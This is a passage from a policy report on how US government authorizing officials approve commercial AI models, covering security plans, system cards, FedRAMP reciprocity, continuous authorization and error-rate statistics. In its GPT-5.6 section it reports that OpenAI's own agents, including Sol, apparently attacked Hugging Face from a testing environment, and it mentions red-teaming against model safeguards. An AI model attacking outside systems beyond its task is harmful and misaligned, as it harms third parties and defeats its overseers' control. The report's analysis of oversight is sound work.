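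DoD also doesn't set a standard for how much evidence is enough, writing that there is currently "no one-size-fits-all answer." It tells data scientists to agree with the official on what each checkpoint must establish. An official may get little more than a scan report unless they know to ask for more, such as an accuracy test on the command's own questions. If a system lacks adequate evidence, the team must record the deficiency in the plan of action, and the official should grant only a limited authorization with conditions. DoD doesn't specify whether a missing accuracy test counts as a deficiency.

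### System cards, outside evaluations and the command's own tests

The developer of a commercial model often has the most detailed evidence about its behavior, and publishes some of it in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and known risks. A system card may cover how readily the model helps with harmful requests, how often it invents facts on a standard set of questions, and whether it exceeded its instructions during testing. The logistics official could learn more about the model's tendencies from a good system card than from the whole security plan.

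But a system card only covers the model as the developer tested it. The developer knew nothing about the command's regulations or standing instructions, and may have run some tests on a version slightly earlier than the one it released. The safeguards can differ too. According to Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, OpenAI claims that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models it released in July 2026, stays below the "Cyber Critical" risk threshold in its own safety policy. To keep it there, OpenAI trained the model to refuse some requests, runs filters that flag possible misuse, and monitors accounts to separate attackers from legitimate security researchers. An agency that gets the model through another company's cloud can't assume that the filters and account monitoring come with it. If they don't, OpenAI's claim is about a product with different safeguards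 from the one the agency uses.

OpenAI also reported using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia A100 chips, or the equivalent, for automated attempts to get around the model's safeguards. That is evidence of serious effort against misuse, but it wouldn't help the logistics official judge whether the assistant confuses two shipping rules.

Outside evaluators have less reason than a developer to present a model favorably. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer technical questions. Outlook Business reports that US officials feared rival nations would use advanced models for espionage or military operations, and wanted to find hazards such as cyberattacks before the public got access. The results would interest an authorizing official, but the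 government was deciding whether to let OpenAI release the models, not whether they suited a particular office. Evaluators also test the version the developer gives them, under conditions that may not match an agency's later setup.

Only the command can test the assistant its staff will use. Its testers could write 200 questions with known answers from the regulations, put them to the finished system and count the errors. The value of the score would depend on the questions, but the test would at least cover the version and configuration staff will use.

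The table compares these kinds of evidence for the logistics command.

| Evidence | Model and configuration | What the official can learn about behavior | Required in the package? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security plan | The command's system as designed | What the assistant can reach and do | Yes |
| Assessment reports | The command's system when assessors tested it | How it responded to the attacks they tried | Yes |
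| Plan of action | The command's system at signing | Faults that someone found and recorded | Yes |
| Model's cybersecurity assessment | The model as supplied | Little beyond its origin and software flaws | Yes, under DoD's rules |
| System card | The developer's model, at or near release | General tendencies and known risks | Neither NIST nor DoD lists it |
| Outside evaluation | The version the evaluators received | Particular dangers, such as skill at hacking | Neither NIST nor DoD lists it |
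| The command's accuracy test | The exact system staff will use | How often it misstates the command's rules | DoD recommends including test results |

An official can ask for anything missing, and a team could reasonably add a system card under DoD's headings for training background or test results, but someone has to think of it. Neither NIST nor DoD assigns anyone to compare the model version in the system card with the one in the security plan.

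### Relying on an assessment made for another use

The command can get some of its evidence through reciprocity, in which one organization reuses another's security assessment or authorization. The largest shared program is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for cloud services. FedRAMP examines a service against common security requirements, and agencies use the results to make their own decisions, so a FedRAMP authorization doesn't replace an agency official's signature.

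In April 2026 FedRAMP authorized ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API Platform, which lets programmers build OpenAI's models into other systems, at its Moderate level. OpenAI used FedRAMP 20x, a newer path to authorization that relies on measured security indicators and automated checks. According to OpenAI (2026), agencies can examine what the assessment covered, which security duties fall to the customer, which features FedRAMP customers can use, and the supporting evidence. This material is mostly about how OpenAI runs its service. OpenAI said agencies could use GPT-5.5, then its most powerful model, but an official can't treat the authorization as a judgment on GPT-5.5's answers.

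For defense users, DoD adds another layer by sorting cloud services into impact levels based on the sensitivity of their data. A FedRAMP authorization counts as Impact Level 2, for public information. A service needs extra controls to reach Impact Level 4, which covers controlled unclassified information (unclassified material that still needs protection). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) can issue a provisional authorization on top of the FedRAMP one, and a command's official can base the command's own ATO on it. In the logistics case, FedRAMP, DISA and the official could each do their job properly without anyone asking the assistant a question about supply regulations.

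DoD's rule on reciprocity for AI would prevent this if reviewers followed it closely. DoD tells reviewers to check that the test results, authorization documents, purchase records and development process meet the requirements of the new use. A reviewer at the command who did this would notice that nobody had tested the model on supply regulations.

The pressure is mostly toward reusing approvals. Carroll concludes that reciprocity "has fallen short of its intended utility", because approvals still don't transfer easily between the services. She proposes a "presumption of adequacy" for defined classes of systems that meet standard critical controls, backed by continuous automated attacks to find weaknesses. One official's valid authorization to operate would then let every service field the system, apart from a list of high-risk exceptions. This is a good way to avoid testing the same password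 controls twice, but a language model's accuracy depends on what people ask it, so the second service's review is the one most likely to catch a problem with the new use.

### Monitoring and "significant change"

After signing, the official depends on monitoring, which DoD requires along with a review of security controls at least once a year and vulnerability scans whenever a team adds a new model. DoD doesn't specify how often to check a model's performance or how much worse it may get before someone must act. DoD writes that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the owners of AI systems will probably need to set those standards. The logistics command could rerun its 200 questions every month and alert the official if more than 5 percent of the answers are wrong, but it would have to choose that schedule and threshold itself. In some cases, an official may accept the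 risk of not monitoring an AI system at all if the file includes a justification in the plan of action and an exception to policy.

Staff also have to decide which changes the official needs to consider. The 2018 RMF describes a significant change as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy posture. NIST gives examples, such as a new operating system, but lets organizations set their own threshold. DoD's rule on adding a model to an approved system likewise leaves the final decision to the official.

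The cybersecurity team gathers the evidence for that decision, but DoD asks it to check for unacceptable cybersecurity risk. Under those instructions, the team has nothing to report if a new model passes the scans but makes twice as many mistakes about regulations.

The official is more likely to hear about some changes than others. If the command gives its assistant access to the ordering system, it adds a connection and a new permission, which security staff routinely record. A switch to another company's model is also easy to see. But the developer might update the model without changing its name. The command's engineers would have done nothing themselves, and might learn of the update only from the developer's release notes. Engineers might also rewrite the standing instructions to make answers shorter, and so drop warnings that staff relied on, without adding any new software to scan.

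There is a reasonable case against sending every change back for approval. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, and the developer may stop supporting the old one. Waiting for approval each time would keep staff on models that the command already knows to be worse. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that software problems had led to civilian deaths while fixes for known operational issues were waiting for an ATO.

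### Continuous authorization and nine model upgrades

DoD's main response to delay is continuous authorization, which stays in force through ongoing monitoring instead of periodic review. It requires three competencies, including continuous monitoring and active cyber defense. The official in effect approves a way of running and updating a system, and relies on the monitoring to detect problems. This works well for ordinary software when automated tests check each release before it goes live.

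When DoD issued the guide in July 2025, it had published criteria for software teams that build security testing into development, but not for AI systems. It wrote that its technology and AI offices would continue working on the AI criteria. The choice of criteria matters because two models that behave very differently could both pass automated tests that only check for software flaws. If the tests include the command's 200 questions, a worse model would fail before staff used it.

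Companies already replace models under continuous authorizations. VIA Science sells eJARVIS, an application that lets Air Force staff ask questions about data in ordinary language. In April 2026 it announced that the Air Force had given eJARVIS a continuous authorization at Impact Level 5, which covers controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection. VIA Science (2026) also claimed to have upgraded its language models nine times while keeping continuous authorization. The company counts from the start of its work with the Air Force, so not all nine upgrades took place under the new approval. If they all came after eJARVIS received its Impact Level 4 authorization in May 2024, the model changed about every eleven weeks on average.

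VIA Science makes this claim in a press release and doesn't explain what the Air Force's official learned about each new model. The official might have approved every upgrade on the basis of fresh test results, and so could have decided nine times whether to accept the new model's errors. Or the official might have seen only that the security monitoring raised no alarm. In that case, the official accepted the risk of the process and left the judgment about each model to VIA Science or to the program's staff.

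VIA Science argues for speed on the grounds that AI models double their ability to write code every 70 days, so an adversary who upgrades at once would soon have twice the capability. If that is right, it is also a reason to inform the official, because a model that can do twice as much can probably do more damage when it goes wrong.

### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

In September 2025 the Department of War announced a new five-phase framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which it intended to provide cyber defense in real time. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it would replace the department's old risk management system, which the department criticized for relying on static checklists and manual processes. The department's chart, DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, matches the phases to the seven steps of the RMF:

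1. Design (Prepare, Categorize and Select): the owner identifies a need, forms a team and chooses requirements for function, cybersecurity and cyber survivability.
2. Build (Implement): engineers put the requirements in place and start sending data to the monitoring systems.
3. Test (Assess): testers evaluate the system and engineers fix what they find, with penetration tests for high-risk systems.
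4. Onboard (Authorize): a cybersecurity service provider, an organization that monitors and defends networks, reviews the risk, checks the critical controls and takes on the system fully or partially.
5. Operations (Monitor): staff follow automated dashboards and alerts, and a watch officer can decide to disconnect a system if the risk is high.

The construct keeps the old sequence but changes who appears in it. The chart refers to the ATO and to continuous authorization but doesn't name the authorizing official in any phase. The service provider reviews the risk in the phase that corresponds to the signature. An official may still sign then, but would depend on the provider's review for information. The watch officer can disconnect a system afterwards.

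The phases don't include any test of an AI model's behavior. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* lists ten core principles, including automation, reciprocity and a real-time authority to operate. AFCEA, a defense communications association, describes a policy that calls for real-time dashboards to detect threats. The principles and the dashboards both concern security. The logistics assistant's dashboard would flag an intruder, but it wouldn't show a wrong answer about hazardous cargo unless the command chose to measure accuracy and send the results there.

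The department has made some progress on putting the construct into practice. In July 2026 its chief information officer issued a memorandum setting minimum requirements for cybersecurity service providers (Edwards, 2026, *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements*). Providers must watch for anomalous, suspicious or malicious activity, triage each incident within three days and notify U.S. Cyber Command within one day. The memorandum covers both AI and conventional systems and remains in effect until July 2028. But a provider watching network traffic would rarely see a model's confident mistake as anomalous.

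The construct hadn't replaced the older process by then. In August 2026 Carroll counted it among a decade of reforms and still described the RMF as the framework that governs military software approval. She found that the ATO was still a major operational obstacle and that reformers had left the first half of the process almost untouched. The department doesn't appear to have published how many systems have gone through the five phases. In late 2026 the construct was official policy and some of its supporting rules were in place, but there was little public evidence of how widely officials used it.

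### GPT-5.6 in government

GPT-5.6 shows how a new model can reach agencies through an authorization already in force. OpenAI postponed the general release in June 2026 at the government's request and limited early access to partners it had named to the government. After CAISI did extra testing, the administration approved a wide release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), companies and the government were negotiating the arrangement "case-by-case, in real time".

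OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on July 9. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, federal customers got the models a day later through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had authorized in April. A source told the reporters that FedRAMP certification applies to the cloud service, including ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform. GPT-5.6 therefore needed no separate FedRAMP authorization, although the service's most powerful model in April was GPT-5.5. OpenAI had said in April that it would add features through FedRAMP's process for notifying agencies of significant changes. It isn't clear whether OpenAI used that process for GPT-5.6, or what an agency official would have learned from such a notice.

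The first federal customers had access to the models a day before GPT-5.6 Sol and other OpenAI models began attacking the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to July 11–13, though reporters at Nextgov/FCW describe the models as reaching agencies weeks after it. Nobody could have warned those first customers' officials about the attack before the models arrived. The useful question for their agencies is whether anyone told the officials after OpenAI found, on July 20, that its own agents were probably responsible.

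No formal notice of that kind appears to be public. Nextgov/FCW's coverage, which cites OpenAI, an unnamed source and FedRAMP director Pete Waterman, doesn't mention an authorizing official who received a warning or reopened a decision. On July 23 Waterman told a FedRAMP conference that companies with a poor approach to information security should not be selling software to anyone. An official who followed the news would have known about the attack by then, but the April authorization data described a service that didn't yet include the model.

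The Department of Health and Human Services, by contrast, got the models in late July, by which time OpenAI had probably already linked its agents to the attack. It made several of them available to all its staff, including Sol at various reasoning-time settings. Its officials could have asked OpenAI whether the attack involved the same version of Sol, and which safeguards had been switched on. They could also have limited staff to Terra and Luna until they had answers. Whether they considered this isn't public either.

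The attack doesn't show that a chat assistant in a health agency is dangerous, because the models were in a testing environment and the agency's staff were using a commercial product with its own restrictions. But the step from a chat product to an agent can be small. Microsoft offers all three GPT-5.6 models in its government cloud, either directly or through a service for building agents. On August 24 Amazon made only Terra and Luna available in its government cloud. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) suggests using them for autonomous coding agents and advanced cybersecurity research. An official who finds "GPT-5.6" in a system's inventory therefore needs to know which of the three models the system uses, whose cloud it runs in and whether it can take actions.

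In September OpenAI and GSA agreed to waive license fees and halve usage charges for federal, state, local and tribal governments, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. An agency that is already a customer can therefore add users at little cost, and its authorizing official may have no reason to revisit the authorization until the next review.

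## Does the official have the time, knowledge and freedom to refuse?

An official who receives good evidence about a model still needs time to read it, enough knowledge to interpret it and a real chance to say no. Researchers have studied these conditions mainly by talking to people who work on authorizations. Most of this research is about software in general, and evidence about AI models is scarce.

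### Where the evidence comes from

Carroll's brief is the most detailed account. She searched public and internal government repositories for data on how long authorizations take, and found no benchmark for the whole process or any stage of it. She relied instead on government documents, academic papers, congressional testimony, news reports and the experience of authorizing officials, program managers and contractors. She shows how the obstacles fit together by following an invented program manager trying to field a commercial drone swarm that uses AI. Carroll warns that her picture of where the time goes is only illustrative, because estimates depend on who gives them. Program managers count from contract award, while officials count from when they receive a complete package.

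Two studies of the authorization process come from the Naval Postgraduate School, which educates military officers. *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) draws on interviews that graduate students conducted in the fall of 2024 with 17 military and civilian staff of the Navy and Air Force. *Quantifying the Risk Management Framework* (Heier and Morales, 2020) examines the Navy's version of the RMF through documents, case studies, expert interviews and visits to the Navy's information warfare command. The pandemic kept the researchers from examining authorization packages in depth, so the study has more on how the process is supposed to work than on what officials did in particular cases.

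Auditors have examined the conditions in which officials decide more than the decisions themselves. Carroll writes that reports by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, have documented compliance failures, gaps in reciprocity and staff shortages. In 2021 GAO found that three of the five weapons programs it reviewed had left cybersecurity process requirements out of their contracts at award. Agencies told GAO for a 2024 report that cloud companies often lacked complete documentation. According to Porchia and Finkenstadt, an earlier GAO review, based partly on a survey of 24 chief information officers, found that most were not carrying out their role effectively, for reasons including a lack of money and staff. None of these findings measures how often officials refuse, or how often a risk they accepted later caused harm.

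### Hundreds of systems and a handful of staff

Authorizing officials are often generals or civilians of similar rank, and they usually have other duties as well. Carroll reports that one official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a few staff to help. Suppose an official has 300 systems, each with an authorization that lasts three years. About 100 decisions fall due every year, or two a week, not counting new systems. With one-year authorizations, it would be about six a week.

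A program's authorization can take a year and still get very little of the official's attention. Porchia and Finkenstadt put the expected timeline at 6 to 18 months, with some cases reaching 24. Before the official's final review, a program works through 17 tasks in sequence in the department's compliance database, which can take from weeks to more than six months. Carroll cites a cybersecurity company's survey of its own 20 projects, some of which took up to 36 months. In more than half of them, staff had to wait for credentials or access to a portal.

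Carroll finds that officials under this pressure judge a package partly by its appearance. They can't know every system in the queue well, so they treat complete and familiar paperwork as a "proxy for the program's rigor and credibility". A package that looks right gets through more easily, regardless of how secure the system is.

This habit probably favors commercial language models over less familiar kinds of AI. A chat assistant in an authorized government cloud comes with the usual plans, scans and inherited controls, so its package can look much like that of a document-sharing tool. If the program manager adds a test showing that the assistant misstates one regulation in twenty, the official sees something unfamiliar and may ask questions that delay approval. A manager who leaves the test out has an easier file to defend, because neither NIST nor DoD strictly requires it.

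Civilian agencies are short of staff too. Agencies told GAO that they wanted new cloud services but didn't want to sponsor the authorizations, partly because they would have to hire more people. FedRAMP calls its ability to hire and keep staff its greatest risk. A company that can't find a sponsor isn't authorized, even though no official has evaluated its product and refused it.

### Who understands the model?

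Officials depend on assessors for technical judgment, and the quality of assessments varies widely. Carroll describes methods ranging from phone approvals to paperwork reviews to physical audits. Some assessors have asked for hardware documents that make no sense for a cloud system, or struggled with containers, a standard way of packaging software to run the same way on different machines. She expects this gap in expertise to widen with AI, because the expertise needed to judge a model's training data and decision boundaries is nothing like the skill needed to complete an RMF package.

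In Carroll's drone case, the assessor has one or two weeks and no experience with AI. The company's engineers don't know the compliance vocabulary, and some of the documents the assessor wants can't exist because of how the model works. The two sides spend weeks rewriting paperwork before the package joins the official's queue. The case is invented, so it is evidence of what practitioners find plausible, not of what happened to any particular model.

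The staff may have had little training even for ordinary systems. Porchia and Finkenstadt's interviewees said that formal training in the process was limited, and that most people discovered their mistakes only at final approval, often because offices follow different procedures.

Heier and Morales trace how a risk rating reaches the official. A Navy validator rates the severity of each failed control and uses risk matrices, grids that combine likelihood and impact into a level such as "moderate". One matrix's output can become another's input, so an early guess can end up looking like a measurement. A more senior assessor, who has time only for spot checks, then recommends approval or denial. Heier and Morales found that neither the validator nor the assessor receives specialized training in risk, and that the Navy's separate systems commands rate likelihood and risk differently.

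A 2020 thesis on Navy practice concludes that authorizing officials, who aren't experts in risk, "usually simply concur" with the assessor, and reports finding no examples to the contrary. It inferred this from the process and its supporting documents. The finding would be damaging if it came from comparing recommendations with decisions. Officials might also agree so often because weak packages never reach them, and the Navy may have changed its practice since 2020.

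If the inference is right, the official's knowledge of a model is only as good as the assessor's, and assessors are especially weak on AI. Officials may not learn much from experience either. Heier and Morales found that the Navy had no defined way to measure whether risk stayed at an acceptable level once a system was in use, so an official could accept the same kind of risk repeatedly without finding out how often it was a mistake.

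### Shopping for an official

A program that can't get one official's attention may look for another. Carroll reports that no central directory shows which officials can approve what, so programs rely on personal contacts. Practitioners call this search "authorizing official shopping". Programs start by looking for anyone with the authority and the time, but they are also drawn to officials with a reputation for asking for less paperwork or applying looser risk assessments. Carroll doesn't estimate how common this is.

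A program can have many authorizing officials to choose from. The Department of the Air Force alone has maintained more than two dozen for different mission areas, and they don't all use the same procedures. The hypothetical drone swarm could go to the Air Force's official for aircraft, the Army's for security forces, the Navy's for research and development, or the Defense Information Systems Agency. The official must have authority over at least one of the intended users, so a program can't simply pick the most lenient one.

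A refusal has less effect if the program can take the system to another official. If the problem is a security flaw, the next assessor has a fair chance of finding it again with the same scanner, but an objection to a model's behavior is less likely to reach the next official. If one official turns down a supply assistant because it kept citing canceled rules in a demonstration, the next may receive a package that doesn't mention the demonstration. Carroll found that officials guard packages so closely that others sometimes don't know a reusable assessment exists, and an earlier refusal would be at least as hard to discover.

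### Why delay can be the safe choice

Carroll argues that officials have an incentive to be cautious. They answer to the agency's chief information officer under FISMA, which emphasizes preventing breaches. An official who refuses, asks for more documents or postpones the decision is legally and institutionally safe, while one who approves quickly is at risk if a breach follows. Program managers have the opposite incentive, because their superiors judge them on whether they deliver a working system on time and within budget. According to Carroll, officials have no budgetary responsibility, and no mechanism holds them accountable for the cost of a delay.

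That last claim may be too broad. The U.S. Army's *Updated Amplifying Guidance for Army Authorizing Officials* (2025) follows NIST in describing officials as typically controlling the system's budget or answering for its mission. Delay does have some consequences for officials in that position. Carroll's account applies best to an official who works in the information technology office and reviews other people's systems.

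It also fits poorly with the thesis by Heier and Morales, in which officials nearly always agree with the recommendation in front of them. Both accounts can be right if officials are cautious early on and passive at the end. An official can insist on several hundred controls, return a package because a form is missing, and then sign the completed file without reassessing the risk. Carroll's fictional official demands every applicable control before signing, fearing that the program will neglect security once it has its ATO. That fear makes most sense if officials see withdrawing an ATO as a weak threat. Carroll reports that programs rarely achieve continuous monitoring, and that officials tend to revisit a system only when its authorization expires.

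Carroll's argument has a further limit when applied to AI. The caution she describes is about breaches, and under DoD's guide the official is not responsible for a model's performance. An official may therefore be very slow to approve an unfamiliar network connection but quite relaxed about an unreliable model.

Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 discourages delay. It sets mandatory timelines across the department, provides for expedited review and appeal when authorizations are late, and requires written justification for delays. The department must also report to Congress twice a year on its ATO decisions, its denials and the qualifications of the people who make them. Carroll says the law also requires written justification for denials, and she calls it the only reform that changes what officials are accountable for. It doesn't apply to the intelligence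 community's officials, and she thinks it is too early to know whether it will change behavior.

Requiring officials to explain denials should improve refusals in general, because a missing form looks like a weak reason when written down. A refusal over model behavior may be harder to write, because DoD hasn't set an acceptable error rate for the official to cite. The official could still cite the statement in DoD's guide that performance metrics should inform risk decisions, if someone had produced those metrics.

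### The push for speed

Pentagon leaders have pushed much harder for speed since January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary for contractors, reports that he listed ATOs, testing and certification, contracting and data sharing among the "blockers" to be eliminated through a "wartime approach". The strategy also calls for vendor arrangements that let the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases.

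In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that barriers such as authority to operate "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". This reasoning is partly sound, because an official who keeps a useful tool from troops has also made a decision with consequences. In its 2025 guidance, the Army already asks the officials who approve network connections to weigh the risk of connecting a system against the risk to the mission of leaving it off.

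The department measures deployment speed more closely than accuracy. Under the strategy, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office must set metrics for how fast priority projects deploy AI and report them every month to the under secretary for research and engineering. DoD's guide sets no such schedule for accuracy, so delays will appear in the monthly figures but inaccuracy may not be reported anywhere.

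The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. It can't waive the duty to assess risks and test safeguards, because that duty comes from FISMA, which is a statute. But the rule that a named official must sign comes from executive policy, as do most of the steps before the signature.

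The limits of the board's authority are uncertain. A department can't normally set aside OMB's rules by itself, though those rules apply differently to national security systems. Congress also assumed in section 1521 that the department issues ATOs. Even if the board never waives a signature, an official who wants three more months to test a model knows that a program can complain to people who can remove the obstacle.

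### Corps commanders as authorizing officials

The Army has given some commanders the power to authorize systems they need. Its July 2025 memorandum, *Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves*, allows corps commanders to act as authorizing officials for the networks their units use in campaigns and deployments. The Army says this is meant to "bridge the gap between cybersecurity authorities and commanders" so that decisions to connect systems help the people fighting.

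A corps commander with this delegated authority must keep training certificates current and attend sessions run by the Army's chief information officer. The commander can't accept risk outside the firewall that encloses the corps's own network or delegate authorization decisions further. But in one of the memorandum's examples, the authorizing official for a corps's cloud is its G-6, the communications staff, so the ban on further delegation may be looser than it appears.

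A commander has real authority over the system and a good understanding of the mission, both of which an official at headquarters may lack. Carroll notes that military instructions give a system's users no formal role in the process, and delegating the decision to a commander partly corrects this. But it also reverses the incentive she describes, because the commander answers for the operation, wants the tool and would feel its absence immediately. NIST doesn't let system owners authorize their own systems, and a commander who authorizes a planning assistant for the corps's own staff is in a similar position, even if someone else formally owns it.

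The firewall limit suits network risks better than model behavior. Malicious software may stay inside the corps's network if the boundary holds, but a model's mistaken summary of enemy positions can leave the network in a briefing or an order, and other units may act on it. The Army's memorandum is about networks and doesn't mention AI models, so the limit on outside risk may never come up when a commander considers a model.

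Under the Army's April 2025 guidance, Army Cyber Command runs its own assessment when a system owner can't reduce a high or very high risk to the Army's network. If the risk is still high after that, the matter goes to a council at the three-star level, co-chaired by the Army's chief information officer and its deputy chief of staff for operations. This gives an official who is worried about a system senior support for refusing it. But the process starts with a cybersecurity rating, so a model that often gives bad advice might never be escalated.

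### Which pressure is stronger for commercial models?

An official's ability to refuse seems to depend on who is backing the model. A small company with an unusual product faces the process Carroll describes, and its package may wait behind those of established programs. At least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that brings commercial technology into the military, has faced a backlog of more than a year. An official can refuse such a company without saying so by taking too long to decide.

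The department's top leaders back the large commercial models. GovCIO Media reports that in December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, which gives its 3 million personnel access to generative AI, and that the platform is one of the strategy's priority projects. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* refers to a plan Hegseth announced at SpaceX to put commercial models such as Grok on classified and unclassified networks. In May 2026 the department signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to deploy AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov, and it has since added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil. To act on doubts about Grok after the announcement, an official would have had to refuse a product the secretary had already promised.

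The 30-day target supports the same conclusion. Porchia and Finkenstadt estimate that even the fastest ordinary authorization takes about six times that long. The Air Force's Fast Track process, which relies on a shorter period of intensive testing, has taken as little as five weeks, still longer than 30 days. The department can therefore meet the target routinely only if existing authorizations cover new models, as they did for GPT-5.6 at civilian agencies. These models become available quickly largely because nobody asks the official for a new decision.

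Officials still have some influence over the conditions of approval. Porchia and Finkenstadt report that programs typically receive a conditional approval with specific monitoring criteria. An official who can't realistically keep a favored model out could limit who uses it, keep it away from systems that act on its output, or set an early end date. Carroll notes that officials already issue one-year authorizations when a program's funding is uncertain. Doubts about a model's reliability would be at least as good a reason for a short authorization.

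### Refusals on record

None of this research describes a real case in which an authorizing official refused or withdrew an authorization because of how a model behaved. The only refusal Carroll describes in detail is fictional. An Army official rejects the Air Force's package for the drone swarm because of its format, its controls and its method of assessment. The program manager builds a new package to suit the Army official instead of waiting for the department's chief information officer to settle the dispute. Nobody in the story objects to how the swarm's AI model behaves. The rejections that Porchia and Finkenstadt's interviewees mention concern mistakes in the process.

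Real cases may exist without a public record, because agencies rarely publish authorization decisions and a program can withdraw before an official formally refuses. An official might also have blocked a model for unreliability and recorded the reason as incomplete documentation. The reports on denials that section 1521 requires could provide the first systematic evidence, if the department gives the grounds for each denial and distinguishes problems with a model's behavior from problems with the security of its host.

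## Can an official accept the risk of model errors?

Of all model behavior, officials have the best chance of knowingly accepting errors, because testers can count them. Where a correct answer exists, two people who mark the same test should reach much the same score. Ordinary mistakes also don't depend on whether a model detects that it is being tested, as misaligned behavior might. An official could therefore refuse a model, or limit its use, because of its measured error rate.

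### Four numbers

The official needs to know how often the model is wrong on the agency's own task, how many times a day people will use it, what an error costs, and what share of errors somebody catches in time. Multiplying them gives an estimate of the harm:

expected harm per day = uses per day × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches × average cost of an error

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, breaks down the expected loss from each use in a similar way. It multiplies the probability of a failure by the probability that the failure gets past the safeguards and causes harm, and then by the severity of the harm. Each factor needs its own evidence, so a good accuracy score can't replace a test of the safeguards. Srivastava, an independent researcher, says nobody has validated the method in practice, but this part of it is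 ordinary probability.

As an illustration, suppose claimants ask the claims agency's assistant 100,000 questions a day, and one answer in 1,000 contains a serious error, which the agency defines as one that could cost a claimant a payment. That makes 100 serious errors a day. If clerks catch 90 of them, ten reach claimants, and if each of those costs a claimant $1,500, the expected harm is $15,000 a day.

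The official should compare this figure with what happens without the assistant. If the agency's telephone staff already misinform 15 claimants a day on the same questions, the assistant would reduce the harm. But the average can mislead, because $1,500 doesn't fully describe the harm to a family that misses its rent. Srivastava keeps such consequences out of the sum and has the evaluator assess them separately.

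### What 3,000 clean trials establish

The error rate in that example was assumed. A real agency has to estimate it from a test, and the size of the test limits what the official can conclude.

Suppose testers put 3,000 questions to the assistant and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000. That probability falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95 percent of tests of this size would find at least one serious error. For n trials with no serious errors, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

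Under this bound, the assistant could be perfect, or it could make 100 serious errors a day at 100,000 uses a day. To bound the rate at one serious error a day, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. The table gives the intermediate steps. Its first three trial counts are Srivastava's, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Trials with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors a day at that rate, with 100,000 uses |
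|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 |
| About 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| About 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Grading takes the most effort. If an expert needs three minutes to check an answer, 3,000 answers take 150 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and 300,000 would take more than seven years. Live use generates 300,000 answers in three days, but they count as trials only if somebody grades them.

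The same evidence can justify one use and not another. If the logistics command's staff ask their assistant 200 questions a day, a bound of 0.1 percent on serious errors allows for one every five days on average, which a commander might well tolerate.

Most models will make some mistakes in testing, and the official has to allow for luck in the number. Suppose the command wants to be confident that its assistant is wrong less than 5 percent of the time, and tests it on 200 questions. Five wrong answers would be an observed rate of 2.5 percent, but the upper bound would be about 5.2 percent, so the assistant would need four or fewer wrong answers to show that it meets the limit. Srivastava requires evaluators to treat a claim as unresolved if the bound exceeds the limit, and to set the limit before the test. Otherwise, a program that wants its tool approved could choose a limit to fit the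 score.

Some agencies do test AI models on their own work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tried OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports. An internal study found that 94 percent of prompts produced "successful, high-quality reports", according to the news outlet FedScoop. An official would want to know how many prompts the study used, because the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 11.5 percent with 100 prompts and about 7.4 percent with 1,000. The official would also want to know whether a well-written report with one invented source counted as a success.

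### The FDA's Elsa assistant

On June 2, 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model, for all of its staff. In its announcement, the FDA said Elsa could summarize reports of side effects and compare drug labels, and that staff were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and pick priority targets for inspection. Commissioner Marty Makary had set a deadline of June 30 for the launch.

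The announcement describes security measures but gives no error rate. Elsa ran in a "high-security GovCloud environment", information stayed inside the agency, and the models did not train on data that companies had submitted. The cloud was Amazon's, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025). It was authorized at FedRAMP's High level, the strictest, according to Chew and Yang's *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (2026), a column for companies that run clinical trials.

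Elsa's host had passed a demanding security review. The FDA doesn't appear to have published Elsa's own authorization letter or named the official who signed it, so we don't know whether the letter set any condition about accuracy.

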